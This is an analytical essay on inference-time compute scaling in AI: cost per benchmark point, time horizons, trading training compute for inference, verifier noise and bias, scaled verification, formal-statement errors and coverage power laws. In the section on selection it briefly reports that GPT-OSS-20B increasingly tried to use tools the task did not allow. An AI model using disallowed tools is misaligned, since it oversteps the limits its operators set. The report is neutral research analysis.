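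There may be no single answer to how much of an improvement is due to a better model and how much to more compute, because better models gain more from extra compute. Suppose that an old model solves 20% of a set of problems with 1 million tokens and 24% with 100 million, while a new one solves 30% and 60%. Changing both the model and the budget adds 40 points. If the budget rises first, compute accounts for 4 points and the new model for 36. If the model changes first, the new model accounts for 10 and compute for 30. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 26 of the 40 points appear only when the two changes are combined.

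AISI's tests are better suited to this question than the mathematics releases because they vary the budget while keeping the model fixed. The same models gained nearly 12 points on FrontierMath when given ten times as many tokens, so compute alone can matter a great deal. Newer models in AISI's tests also got more from a large budget on average, but on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, they did worse than the models they replaced.

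## The case that cost is the limit: gains that need ever larger budgets

A system can keep improving with more compute and still reach a point where nobody wants to pay for the next improvement. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Ord doesn't dispute that more compute improves performance. His concern is the cost of each improvement, which users pay again on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once.

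### A constant multiple for every point

With log-linear returns, each extra percentage point on a benchmark multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Ord has observed that raising a score from 20% to 80% often takes about 100 times the compute, as it did for o1 on the AIME. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, or about 8% more compute for each point. At that rate, if a score of 20% costs $1 per task, 30% costs $2.15, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100.

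Costs rise in much the same way when a system just repeats the most basic approach. Ord notes that the repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues look like o1's between 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 was doing better than repeated sampling, but outsiders couldn't tell because OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis.

The hundredfold figure has many exceptions. Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or climb at a different, often slower, rate. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute raised scores by 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 6.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. At those rates, gaining 60 points would take about 130,000 times the compute on FrontierMath and 3 billion times on Humanity's Last Exam. These extrapolations are unreliable because the slopes come from narrow ranges of budget and an S-curve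 is flatter near its ends than in the middle.

On a single task, with independent attempts and a perfect verifier, raising the chance of success from 20% to 80% takes only about seven times as many attempts. The same gain on a benchmark usually takes a larger increase because benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones.

Percentage points can also understate the value of the last gains. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure AI ability, notes that the last five points before perfect reliability can be worth much more than five points near the middle of the scale. One alternative is to count "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. For a task with a perfect verifier and a 1% success rate per attempt, each extra nine takes another 229 attempts, or about $916 at the prices used earlier, so returns measured in nines are linear. On a whole benchmark, each nine costs more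 than the last because the tasks still unsolved are the hardest.

### Time horizons and token budgets

AISI has measured how token budgets affect a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

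So using 20 times as many tokens makes the horizon 7 times longer. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or 0.65. Doubling the horizon then takes 2.9 times the tokens, and a tenfold increase takes 10^(1/0.65), or about 35 times. This estimate rests on two rounded data points. For one recent model, the same 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which implies that a tenfold gain takes about 47 times the tokens.

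The table extends the trend by another factor of ten. Its token costs use Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, and range from $8 per million tokens if the model only reads to $40 per million if it only writes. The assumed cost of a human expert is $100 an hour.

| Time horizon | Token budget | Cost of tokens | Cost of expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.5 million | $20–$100 | $200 |
| 14 hours | 50 million | $400–$2,000 | $1,400 |
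| 140 hours (extrapolated) | 1.7 billion | $14,000–$69,000 | $14,000 |

In a separate July post, METR (2026) proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI agents. In this example, the two costs cross between 7 and 140 hours of human work, depending on what share of the tokens are output tokens. The range is wide because the two costs grow at similar rates. METR notes this weakness in its measure. The table also overstates the cost of a typical run, since a budget is a cap and many runs succeed before reaching it.

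Another AISI result at first seems to conflict with this one. AISI found the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve each of 289 hacking and software tasks. That minimum rose with the time a human needs for the task, raised to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needed between 5 and 10 times the tokens, not 35.

The difference is that a minimum comes from the luckiest run by the most efficient model, while a time horizon requires one model to succeed reliably. Suppose an attempt at a short task succeeds 80% of the time, but an attempt at a task seven times as long succeeds only 42% of the time. The longer task takes seven times the tokens per attempt, and the agent needs three attempts to have an 80% chance of success. It therefore needs 21 times the tokens, close to AISI's twentyfold increase. The successful run that uses the fewest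 tokens still needs only seven times as many. Real agents can often repair a mistake without starting again, but repairs take tokens too.

AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This supports the claim that newer models make better use of large budgets. It also means that the gap between what models can do with large budgets and with small ones is growing.

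### Larger tasks or a larger share of human cost

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference bills rise. Models now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. Models may also be spending more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Redwood uses "inference scaling" only for this second kind of increase, because only it brings AI closer to costing more than human labour for the same work.

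Based on AISI's figures, longer tasks account for a factor of 7 in the twentyfold increase, and a rise in tokens per hour of human work accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.9.

Redwood expects a model's costs to grow roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, and faster after that. Where answers are easy to check, it imagines a long stretch in which doubling the task length takes eight times the compute. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

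Ord had reached a less hopeful conclusion from a METR chart of time horizons against spending. Ord divided the budget a model needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. GPT-5's hourly cost rose from $13 for 45-minute tasks to $120 for 2-hour tasks. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

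This method also has the problem noted above that a budget is a cap, so it must cover the most expensive runs that count toward the horizon, including successes on much longer tasks. Based on token counts from METR's runs, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For recent leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones, but counting failures doesn't produce an upward trend either. On these software tasks, cost doesn't yet limit ordinary use. It matters more for pushing a given model well past its usual horizon.

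### Trading training for inference

A developer can often reach the same score with less training and more inference. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute. Those trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% on GPQA Diamond using 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

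Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order less training, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders, and 14 is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found for Hex. The number of operations probably differs by less than the number of tokens, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

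Whether spending less on training and more on inference saves money depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer cuts the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $100 million, but every task then needs 14 times the tokens at the same price. The developer loses money overall if the inference bill would otherwise have been more than about $69 million. Cheaper tokens from a smaller model would raise that break-even point. It usually makes more sense to train a popular model for longer and cut the cost of each answer. Extra inference is far cheaper than a new training run when the goal is to solve a single hard problem.

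Extra reinforcement learning has raised accuracy less than extra test-time compute. Ord compared o1's two charts and found that 100 times the test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Developers could accept those returns while reinforcement learning was a small part of training costs. Ord argues that they can't repeat the increase now that reinforcement learning is a large part of those costs.

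The trade also has limits. Beyond some number of tokens, a model with a given amount of training stops improving, and beyond some amount of training, a model needs more tokens to benefit from more. The gain per extra token also varies by task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench.

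Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a given amount of training sets an upper limit on what inference can add. The evidence for a strict limit is weak, because most of the curves of score against tokens connect averages for different models instead of following one model as its budget grows. A drop in score at the highest token counts could mean only that some mediocre models write a lot. The curves flattened for the models released in each half-year, but on most benchmarks the token count at which scores peaked grew over time.

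Developers can also train models on the output of expensive inference. One model uses a lot of compute to produce good solutions, and its successor learns to produce them directly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. The developer then pays for the long computation once instead of every time someone asks. We can't tell from Ruiloba Portilla's data whether AI companies do this, but falling prices make it easier to afford.

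### Falling prices against rising budgets

In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle. According to Forethought, an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year and that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper, so the cost falls by a factor of about 4 a year. At that rate, closing the thousandfold gap would take about five years.

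In later estimates, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls much faster. Ruiloba Portilla cites Epoch AI's range, a fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Ruiloba Portilla's own estimate has a median of 73. It covers the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks, so it also counts savings from models that use fewer tokens.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time for a thousandfold fall |
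|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Ord's assumption | 5.0 years |
| 9 times | Epoch AI, low end | 3.1 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, median | 1.8 years |
| 73 times | Ruiloba Portilla, median | 1.6 years |
| 900 times | Epoch AI, high end | 1.0 year |

The estimates depend heavily on the method. When Ruiloba Portilla weighted the same data by statistical precision, the estimated yearly fall was 32,000-fold, mainly because o1 was so expensive at launch. Leaving out the performance level that o1 distorted reduced the estimate to 27-fold. Even the slower of these rates would have closed o3's gap in about two years, so Ord's figure of five years now looks too long. No one knows how long such falls can continue.

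Bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper. METR quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while getting the best available performance requires spending more and more.

A simple model shows how much is worth spending. Suppose that solving a task is worth V dollars and that each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the chance of success. At a spending level of C dollars, one more dollar adds Vb / (C ln 10) in expected value. It pays to keep spending until that equals one dollar, which happens at

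C = Vb / ln 10.

With Ord's 30 points per tenfold increase, b is 0.3 and C is 13% of V, so it would be worth spending $130 on a $1,000 task and $130,000 on a $1 million one. The formula doesn't include the price of tokens, so if tokens become ten times cheaper, the best amount to spend stays the same. That amount then buys ten times the compute, which adds another 30 points as long as the line stays straight. Cost therefore limits how much compute is worth using at any given time, but that limit rises in proportion as tokens get cheaper.

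Ord argues that developers should try to give the curve a steeper slope or a higher plateau, since making a system cheaper by a constant factor only shifts the curve to the left. In game search, for example, alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the result, which at best halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed. In METR's tests on machine-learning research tasks, human experts had a steeper curve than any of the models of the time, so they gained more from extra hours.

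### What AI proofs have cost

AI solutions to mathematical problems now range from cheap to very expensive. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the compute AI used to solve nine open problems. The average was 2.7 × 10^19 operations, or about $110 per problem, and individual problems ranged from about $7 to $330 at the same price per operation. Translating proofs into Lean cost far more, averaging $940 over 49 problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost $2.7 million, about 24,500 times the average for the nine open problems.

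Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain because AI companies release only scattered clues about how much compute they use. The Navier–Stokes figure has some support. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, and the run's 130 billion output tokens would cost $5.2 million at Anthropic's list price. The $110 average has less support because it is based on nine problems that may not be typical.

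The average also leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the problems in its October release. If every attempt had cost $110, each full solution would have cost about $1,800. That is still much less than a mathematician's time would cost. Binder takes one research paper, about 0.37 years of full-time work, as a rough lower bound on the human effort, which would cost $37,000 at a salary of $100,000.

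Cost was no obstacle for most of the problems AI has solved, but it matters for the hardest ones. The Navier–Stokes run cost more than the problem's $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim, and few mathematicians could have paid for it. A run 100 times as large would cost $270 million. A few companies and governments could afford that, but it would be hard to justify for one theorem.

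### Waiting time

More money buys more agents, but if each step of a task needs the result of the previous step, a thousand agents finish no sooner than one.

Each Navier–Stokes agent wrote about 41 tokens per second on average, including time spent waiting for tools and messages. At that speed, one agent would have needed 100 years to write what 10,000 agents wrote in 88 hours. The run was possible only because most of the work could happen in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, 10,000 agents can do a job at most about 100 times as fast as one if even 1% of it has to happen in sequence.

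Token budgets show only roughly how long a run takes, because most evaluations by McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. If half of a 50-million-token budget is output, a single agent needs about a week at 41 tokens per second. At the same share and speed, the 1.7 billion tokens in the extrapolated 140-hour example would take about eight months, far longer than a human expert would need.

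Splitting the work into parallel attempts helps least on tasks where long runs matter most. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts added the most on medical conversations and exam questions, where the model only has to write an answer, and the least on software, command-line and research-mathematics tasks, where the model works step by step in an environment that keeps its earlier changes.

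Smaller models and faster chips shorten each step, so the limit on waiting time also moves. Progress also makes very long runs pointless, because if the time a job takes falls by a factor of f each year, anyone facing a run longer than 1/ln f years would get the answer sooner by waiting for a faster system. That threshold is about nine months if f is 4 and three months if f is 50, although speed is unlikely to improve 50-fold a year because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware that is no faster.

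## Can more compute buy better verification?

The false-positive bound assumes that the verifier's error rate stays the same however much compute the system uses. But a system can also use compute for checking, by asking a judge several times, asking several judges or running more tests. If extra checking could make the false-positive rate arbitrarily low, the bound would rise toward 100%, and only the compute available for checking would limit accuracy.

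### Noise and bias

A verifier may accept a wrong answer because of noise, a chance slip that another check would probably catch. It may also accept one because of bias, which means it can't recognise the mistake and so accepts the answer every time.

Suppose that 0.5% of wrong answers pass every check, while the rest pass each check 5% of the time, independently. Right answers always pass, and the model is right on 1% of its attempts. If the system accepts an answer only after it passes k checks, the false-positive rate is

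f = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05^k.

The table puts this into the earlier formula for accuracy and compares it with a verifier that has the same noise but no bias.

| Checks per answer | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

With one check, the two verifiers look almost the same. Three checks remove nearly all the noise, and further checks of the same kind add less than a percentage point. Halving the share of wrong answers that always pass, from 0.5% to 0.25%, would raise the limit from 67% to 80%.

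Real verifiers also reject some right answers, so systems usually take a majority vote or an average of several checks instead of requiring all of them to pass. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the checks tend to give, even if it is wrong. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the bound if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

That happened on MATH-500 with the eight language-model judges. Replacing one check by a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such checks multiplied the acceptance rate of right answers by 1.03 and that of wrong answers by 1.05. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine checks changed the system's accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, it cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates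 and 4.8 points with 64.

The effect also depends on which model is judging. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested models on pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, from cases left over from its own experiments. Voting over five tries lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the right solution from 43% to 35%, but raised o1-preview's from 85% to 92%. GPT-4o did worse than chance on these pairs, so voting made its bias toward the wrong solution more consistent.

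### When a model ranks its own answers

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured noise and bias separately. Take one right answer and one wrong answer to the same problem, and let q be the chance that a scoring method rates the wrong one at least as high as the right one. This chance of error splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q).

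The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance, or noise. If the judge always picks the wrong answer, q is 1 and the error is all bias. Averaging more scores pushes q toward 0 if the judge scores the right answer higher on average, and toward 1 if it scores the wrong answer higher.

Suppose q is 40% for nine out of ten pairs and 80% for the tenth. The average error is 44%, made up of 21 points of squared bias and 23 of variance. With unlimited scoring, the judge always ranks the nine pairs correctly and the tenth incorrectly, leaving an error of 10% that is all bias. Squared bias has fallen from 21 points to 10, so it can also fall at first, as it did in the experiments, before levelling off.

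The main experiments used two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each wrote 128 answers per problem and then judged its own answers. The problems came from the February 2025 HMMT mathematics contest, a set of 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and a set of 100 reasoning puzzles. The researchers ran each scoring method 20 times to estimate q.

They compared three methods. The first scores each answer alone. The second, the tournament method of *V1* (2026), compares pairs of answers with similar scores. The third, a new method called SCORPIO, shuffles the 128 answers into 32 groups of four and asks the model to score the answers in each group together. It then repeats this with new random groups and averages each answer's scores.

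One contest problem shows why joint scoring can reduce bias. GPT-OSS-20B gave the right answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 attempts and the same wrong answer, 576, in 67, so majority voting would have chosen the wrong one. The wrong solutions assumed that three unknowns were all greater than 1, although the problem required only that they be positive. The model scored one of these solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 tries when judging it alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 tries when judging it in random groups of four. In one such group, the model detected that the final answers differed and found the false assumption.

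On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger alternative's, and it matched that alternative's best result with 17% to 41% less compute. On programming, all the methods reached about the same accuracy. Larger groups didn't always help, since groups of eight increased bias on the programming problems.

SCORPIO's accuracy still levelled off, on average 14.3 points below pass@128 across both models and all three sets of problems. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate the fall in variance and estimate that this share would eventually reach 91% to 99%.

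That estimate is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. With unlimited scoring, even an excellent judge ranks almost every pair the same way each time, so nearly all its remaining error is bias by definition. The size of that error matters more. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of pairs on the mathematics contest and 23% on programming.

A more capable model showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and then scored them with SCORPIO. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. The model compared summaries of the attempts, which may have left out details it needed to tell the attempts apart.

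Better selection could still add a lot to the best current systems. On the Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard, going from one attempt to the best of five adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. A system would need a perfect verifier to get the whole gain.

Using another model as the judge reduced bias more than repetition did. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the share of misranked pairs fell from 17% to 7% on mathematics and from 23% to 13% on programming. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, so the gain didn't come from compute alone. But a judge that is no better overall can still make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen on programming, yet the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those. Combining the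 two judges might correct some errors that neither would correct by repeating its own checks.

Selection matters even more when a system builds new answers from old ones. In each of ten rounds, one such method shows the model several of its earlier answers and asks for a better one. Increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 took 16 times the compute and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on programming by 6 points. In 5.8% of the initial answers to one problem, the model tried to use tools that the task didn't allow, and by the end it did so in 40%. When SCORPIO used a biased judge to discard the worse half of the answers after each round, this mistake almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

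### Scaled verification that raised accuracy

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported much larger gains from checking. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. The system averaged the verdicts for each solution. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, it compared each pair of them 100 times.

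On one AIME problem, the right answer appeared once in 200 solutions, while one wrong answer appeared 124 times. The checks scored the right solution at 98% and the most common wrong answer at 36%. A vote for the most common answer could not have found the right one, however many solutions the model wrote.

Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the model wrote more solutions, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. They kept the number of checks per candidate fixed and measured accuracy only on problems with at least one right answer among the candidates. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to include a right solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. The simple false-positive bound doesn't capture this effect because it doesn't distinguish between right answers.

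At full scale, this checking took about 130 million output tokens per AIME problem, which cost $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early would have cut the cost to about $200.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, a system that combined up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging the ten highest-ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, worse than the 72.7% from the top-ranked one alone. Weaver discarded poor verifiers and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. It reached 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for coverage.

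The table compares the two approaches on individual benchmarks.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Scaled verification | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, AIME (15 problems) | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU Pro | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

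The AIME result comes from a single run on 15 problems, and the gain over voting is only four problems. Weaver's result on GPQA is also uncertain. The combined score that got only about 43% right on GPQA in Iyengar's tests was Weaver's, applied to 646 questions instead of the 198 in the Diamond set. The question sets differ, but the gap in accuracy is large enough to cast doubt on how widely the GPQA gain applies.

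Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree, using answers labeled right or wrong for only about 1% of the questions. The calculation assumes that, among right answers and among wrong answers, the verifiers make mistakes independently. Verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes break this assumption, and their agreement can make them look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

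They also trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and added 0.57% to the compute used to generate the answers. So a system can get most of the benefit of dozens of large verifiers without running them on every question, at least when the questions are like those used to train the small model.

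A small verifier can also use information from the whole set of candidate answers. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained one to process the language model's internal representations of all 64 answers together, in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. It chose the right answer on 58.7% of problems from AMC12, another mathematics competition, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. The same network trained to process one answer at a time did no better than a simpler verifier, so the gain came from using the other answers. The researchers tested only mathematics, and the advantage became consistent only with 16 or more answers.

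Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, compared repeating an evaluation with combining different criteria. Their judge had to pick the successful attempt from pairs of attempts at command-line tasks. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. With any one of three criteria, its accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4%. Combining all three raised it to 78.3%, slightly higher than repeating the same evaluation 16 times.

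Gains can be much larger on narrow tasks. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used a trained verifier to cut selection error to 3.1%, from 24.7% with majority voting. But simple arithmetic can check a Countdown answer perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about tasks without such a check.

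### Proof checkers and misstated theorems

Formal mathematics comes closest to error-free verification, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts no invalid proofs. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If it doesn't, a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem, and checking the proof again won't reveal the mistake.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, shows how often formal statements fail to match the intended mathematics, even with expert review. Contributors have fixed 291 such statements. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating informal statements that were accurate and explicit. Others came from sources that were wrong or left out conditions that mathematicians take for granted.

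Extra compute helps find these mistakes. The project regularly runs automated provers that try to prove or disprove its statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements rather than new mathematics. For example, an easy disproof of a simple special case suggests that one of the definitions is wrong. The collection also has 2,144 test statements that check whether definitions behave as expected.

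Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof gives further protection. OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof used the statement already in this collection, changing only technical details such as imports and notation. People had therefore reviewed the statement independently of the system that proved it, and one review covers every later attempt to prove the same statement.

Many new results have no such statement. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object. The Lean version leaves out this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. The benchmark contains 197 formal statements from 18 projects, each paired with the mathematics it should express. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of six models, was right 82.7% of the time about whether the two matched.

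The benchmark's labels could contain mistakes, since GPT-6 Astra assigned most of them and a person reviewed only the uncertain cases. The 110 mismatches also don't measure how common such mismatches are, because Qiu and colleagues searched project histories for likely mistakes. Still, checking a statement takes much less work than checking a long proof by hand. In one large project, the main theorem's statement depended on 227 linked items, and a selection tool picked out 14 of them that needed review for meaning.

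### Software tests

Rerunning a deterministic software test gives the same result, so repetition can't reduce its false positives. More compute helps only if it produces new tests that check something the old ones missed and correctly specify what the program should do.

Fixed tests miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, but adjusting the threshold on a learned score can partly correct for this. With 16 of 19 reward models, a larger Llama model's wrong answers on MATH-500 passed a fixed score threshold more often than a smaller model's. When Iyengar set separate thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so someone has to write more demanding tests.

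Sometimes the useful extra work is running the program under realistic conditions, which can provide evidence that rereading the code cannot. Kwok and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Two attempts produced faster queries. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database, then compared its output with the new query's. In the failed one, the agent created a new database and never checked the results on the real one.

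Verification can also reduce accuracy if the system has only one candidate. On a benchmark of real software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% with one attempt at each. Discarding any change that a language-model verifier rated below 50% lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct changes.

### Tasks with slow or missing ground truth

These experiments all measured the verifier against answer keys, tests or other labels, which many important tasks lack. A medical trial may take years to show whether a treatment works, and a company that tries one strategy may never learn how another would have done.

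Without ground truth, developers can measure a judge's noise but not its bias. They can ask it the same question 20 times and see whether its verdicts become more consistent, but this won't show whether the verdicts are right. A judge that became more consistent in preferring a persuasive mistake would appear to improve. Measuring agreement between judges has the same weakness if they learned the same mistake.

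More compute can still help when part of the work can be checked. A system can run the code behind a scientific claim, repeat a calculation or look up the sources in a report. But passing those checks doesn't show that the overall conclusion is right. This may be one reason extra tokens added so little on HealthBench.

In the remaining cases, better verification has to wait for evidence from the world, such as the results of a clinical trial, which more tokens can't speed up. Simulations can replace some trials, but running a simulation again won't remove the bias caused by errors in it.

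## Is a correct answer within the model's reach?

Even a perfect verifier can't help if none of the candidates is correct. The value of more attempts therefore depends on how fast coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rises, and on whether some problems stay unsolved however many attempts a model makes.

### Coverage over four orders of magnitude

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem on most tasks. Coverage rose with more attempts for almost every model they tried.

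| Model and task | Attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 1 → 10,000 | 0.02% → 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 1 → 10,000 | 0.27% → 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 → 10,000 | 79.8% → 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software issues | 1 → 250 | 15.9% → 56% |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contests | 10,000 | 0% |

Some of the rise on MATH may come from lucky guessing. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a tiny model that writes 10,000 answers will guess some of them correctly without solving the problem. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass tests.

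Extra attempts can also make no difference. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest problem, even though the largest has 12 billion parameters, several times as many as Gemma-2B. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data contained less code.

Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar shapes with attempts on a logarithmic axis, but the stronger models' curves lay further to the left. For example, raising coverage from 40% to 60% takes about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a strong one, but the strong model needs far fewer attempts to reach 40%.

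### Why failures fall so slowly

As a model makes more attempts at a single problem, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially, but the share of unsolved problems across a benchmark falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes the difference to the mix of easy and hard problems.

Let θ be the model's success rate on a problem. The share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^n, which for small θ is close to e^(−nθ). Problems with θ well above 1/n have almost all fallen by then, so what remains is roughly the problems with θ below 1/n. If the share of problems with success rates below x shrinks in proportion to x^α as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to

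n^(−α).

The average follows a power law, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if success rates near zero have this distribution.

A common model for θ is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Bay and Yearick derive the exact unsolved share under this distribution, B(α, β + n) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 1, which gives an average success rate of 23%, and compares this mix of problems with a benchmark where every problem has that rate.

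| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, all problems alike | Unsolved, mixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 5.7% |

To halve the failures, a system has to multiply its attempts by some factor m such that (mn)^(−α) is half of n^(−α). This means m^α = 2, so

m = 2^(1/α).

Halving the failures takes twice as many attempts when α = 1, four times as many when α = 0.5, ten times as many when α = 0.3, and about a thousand times as many when α = 0.1.

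On MATH, a hundredfold increase in attempts cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate from 20.2% to 4.7%. This implies an α of roughly 0.32, so halving the failure rate takes about nine times as many attempts. Six of the 128 problems were still unsolved after 10,000 attempts each. If the trend continued, solving three of those six would take about 90,000 attempts per problem.

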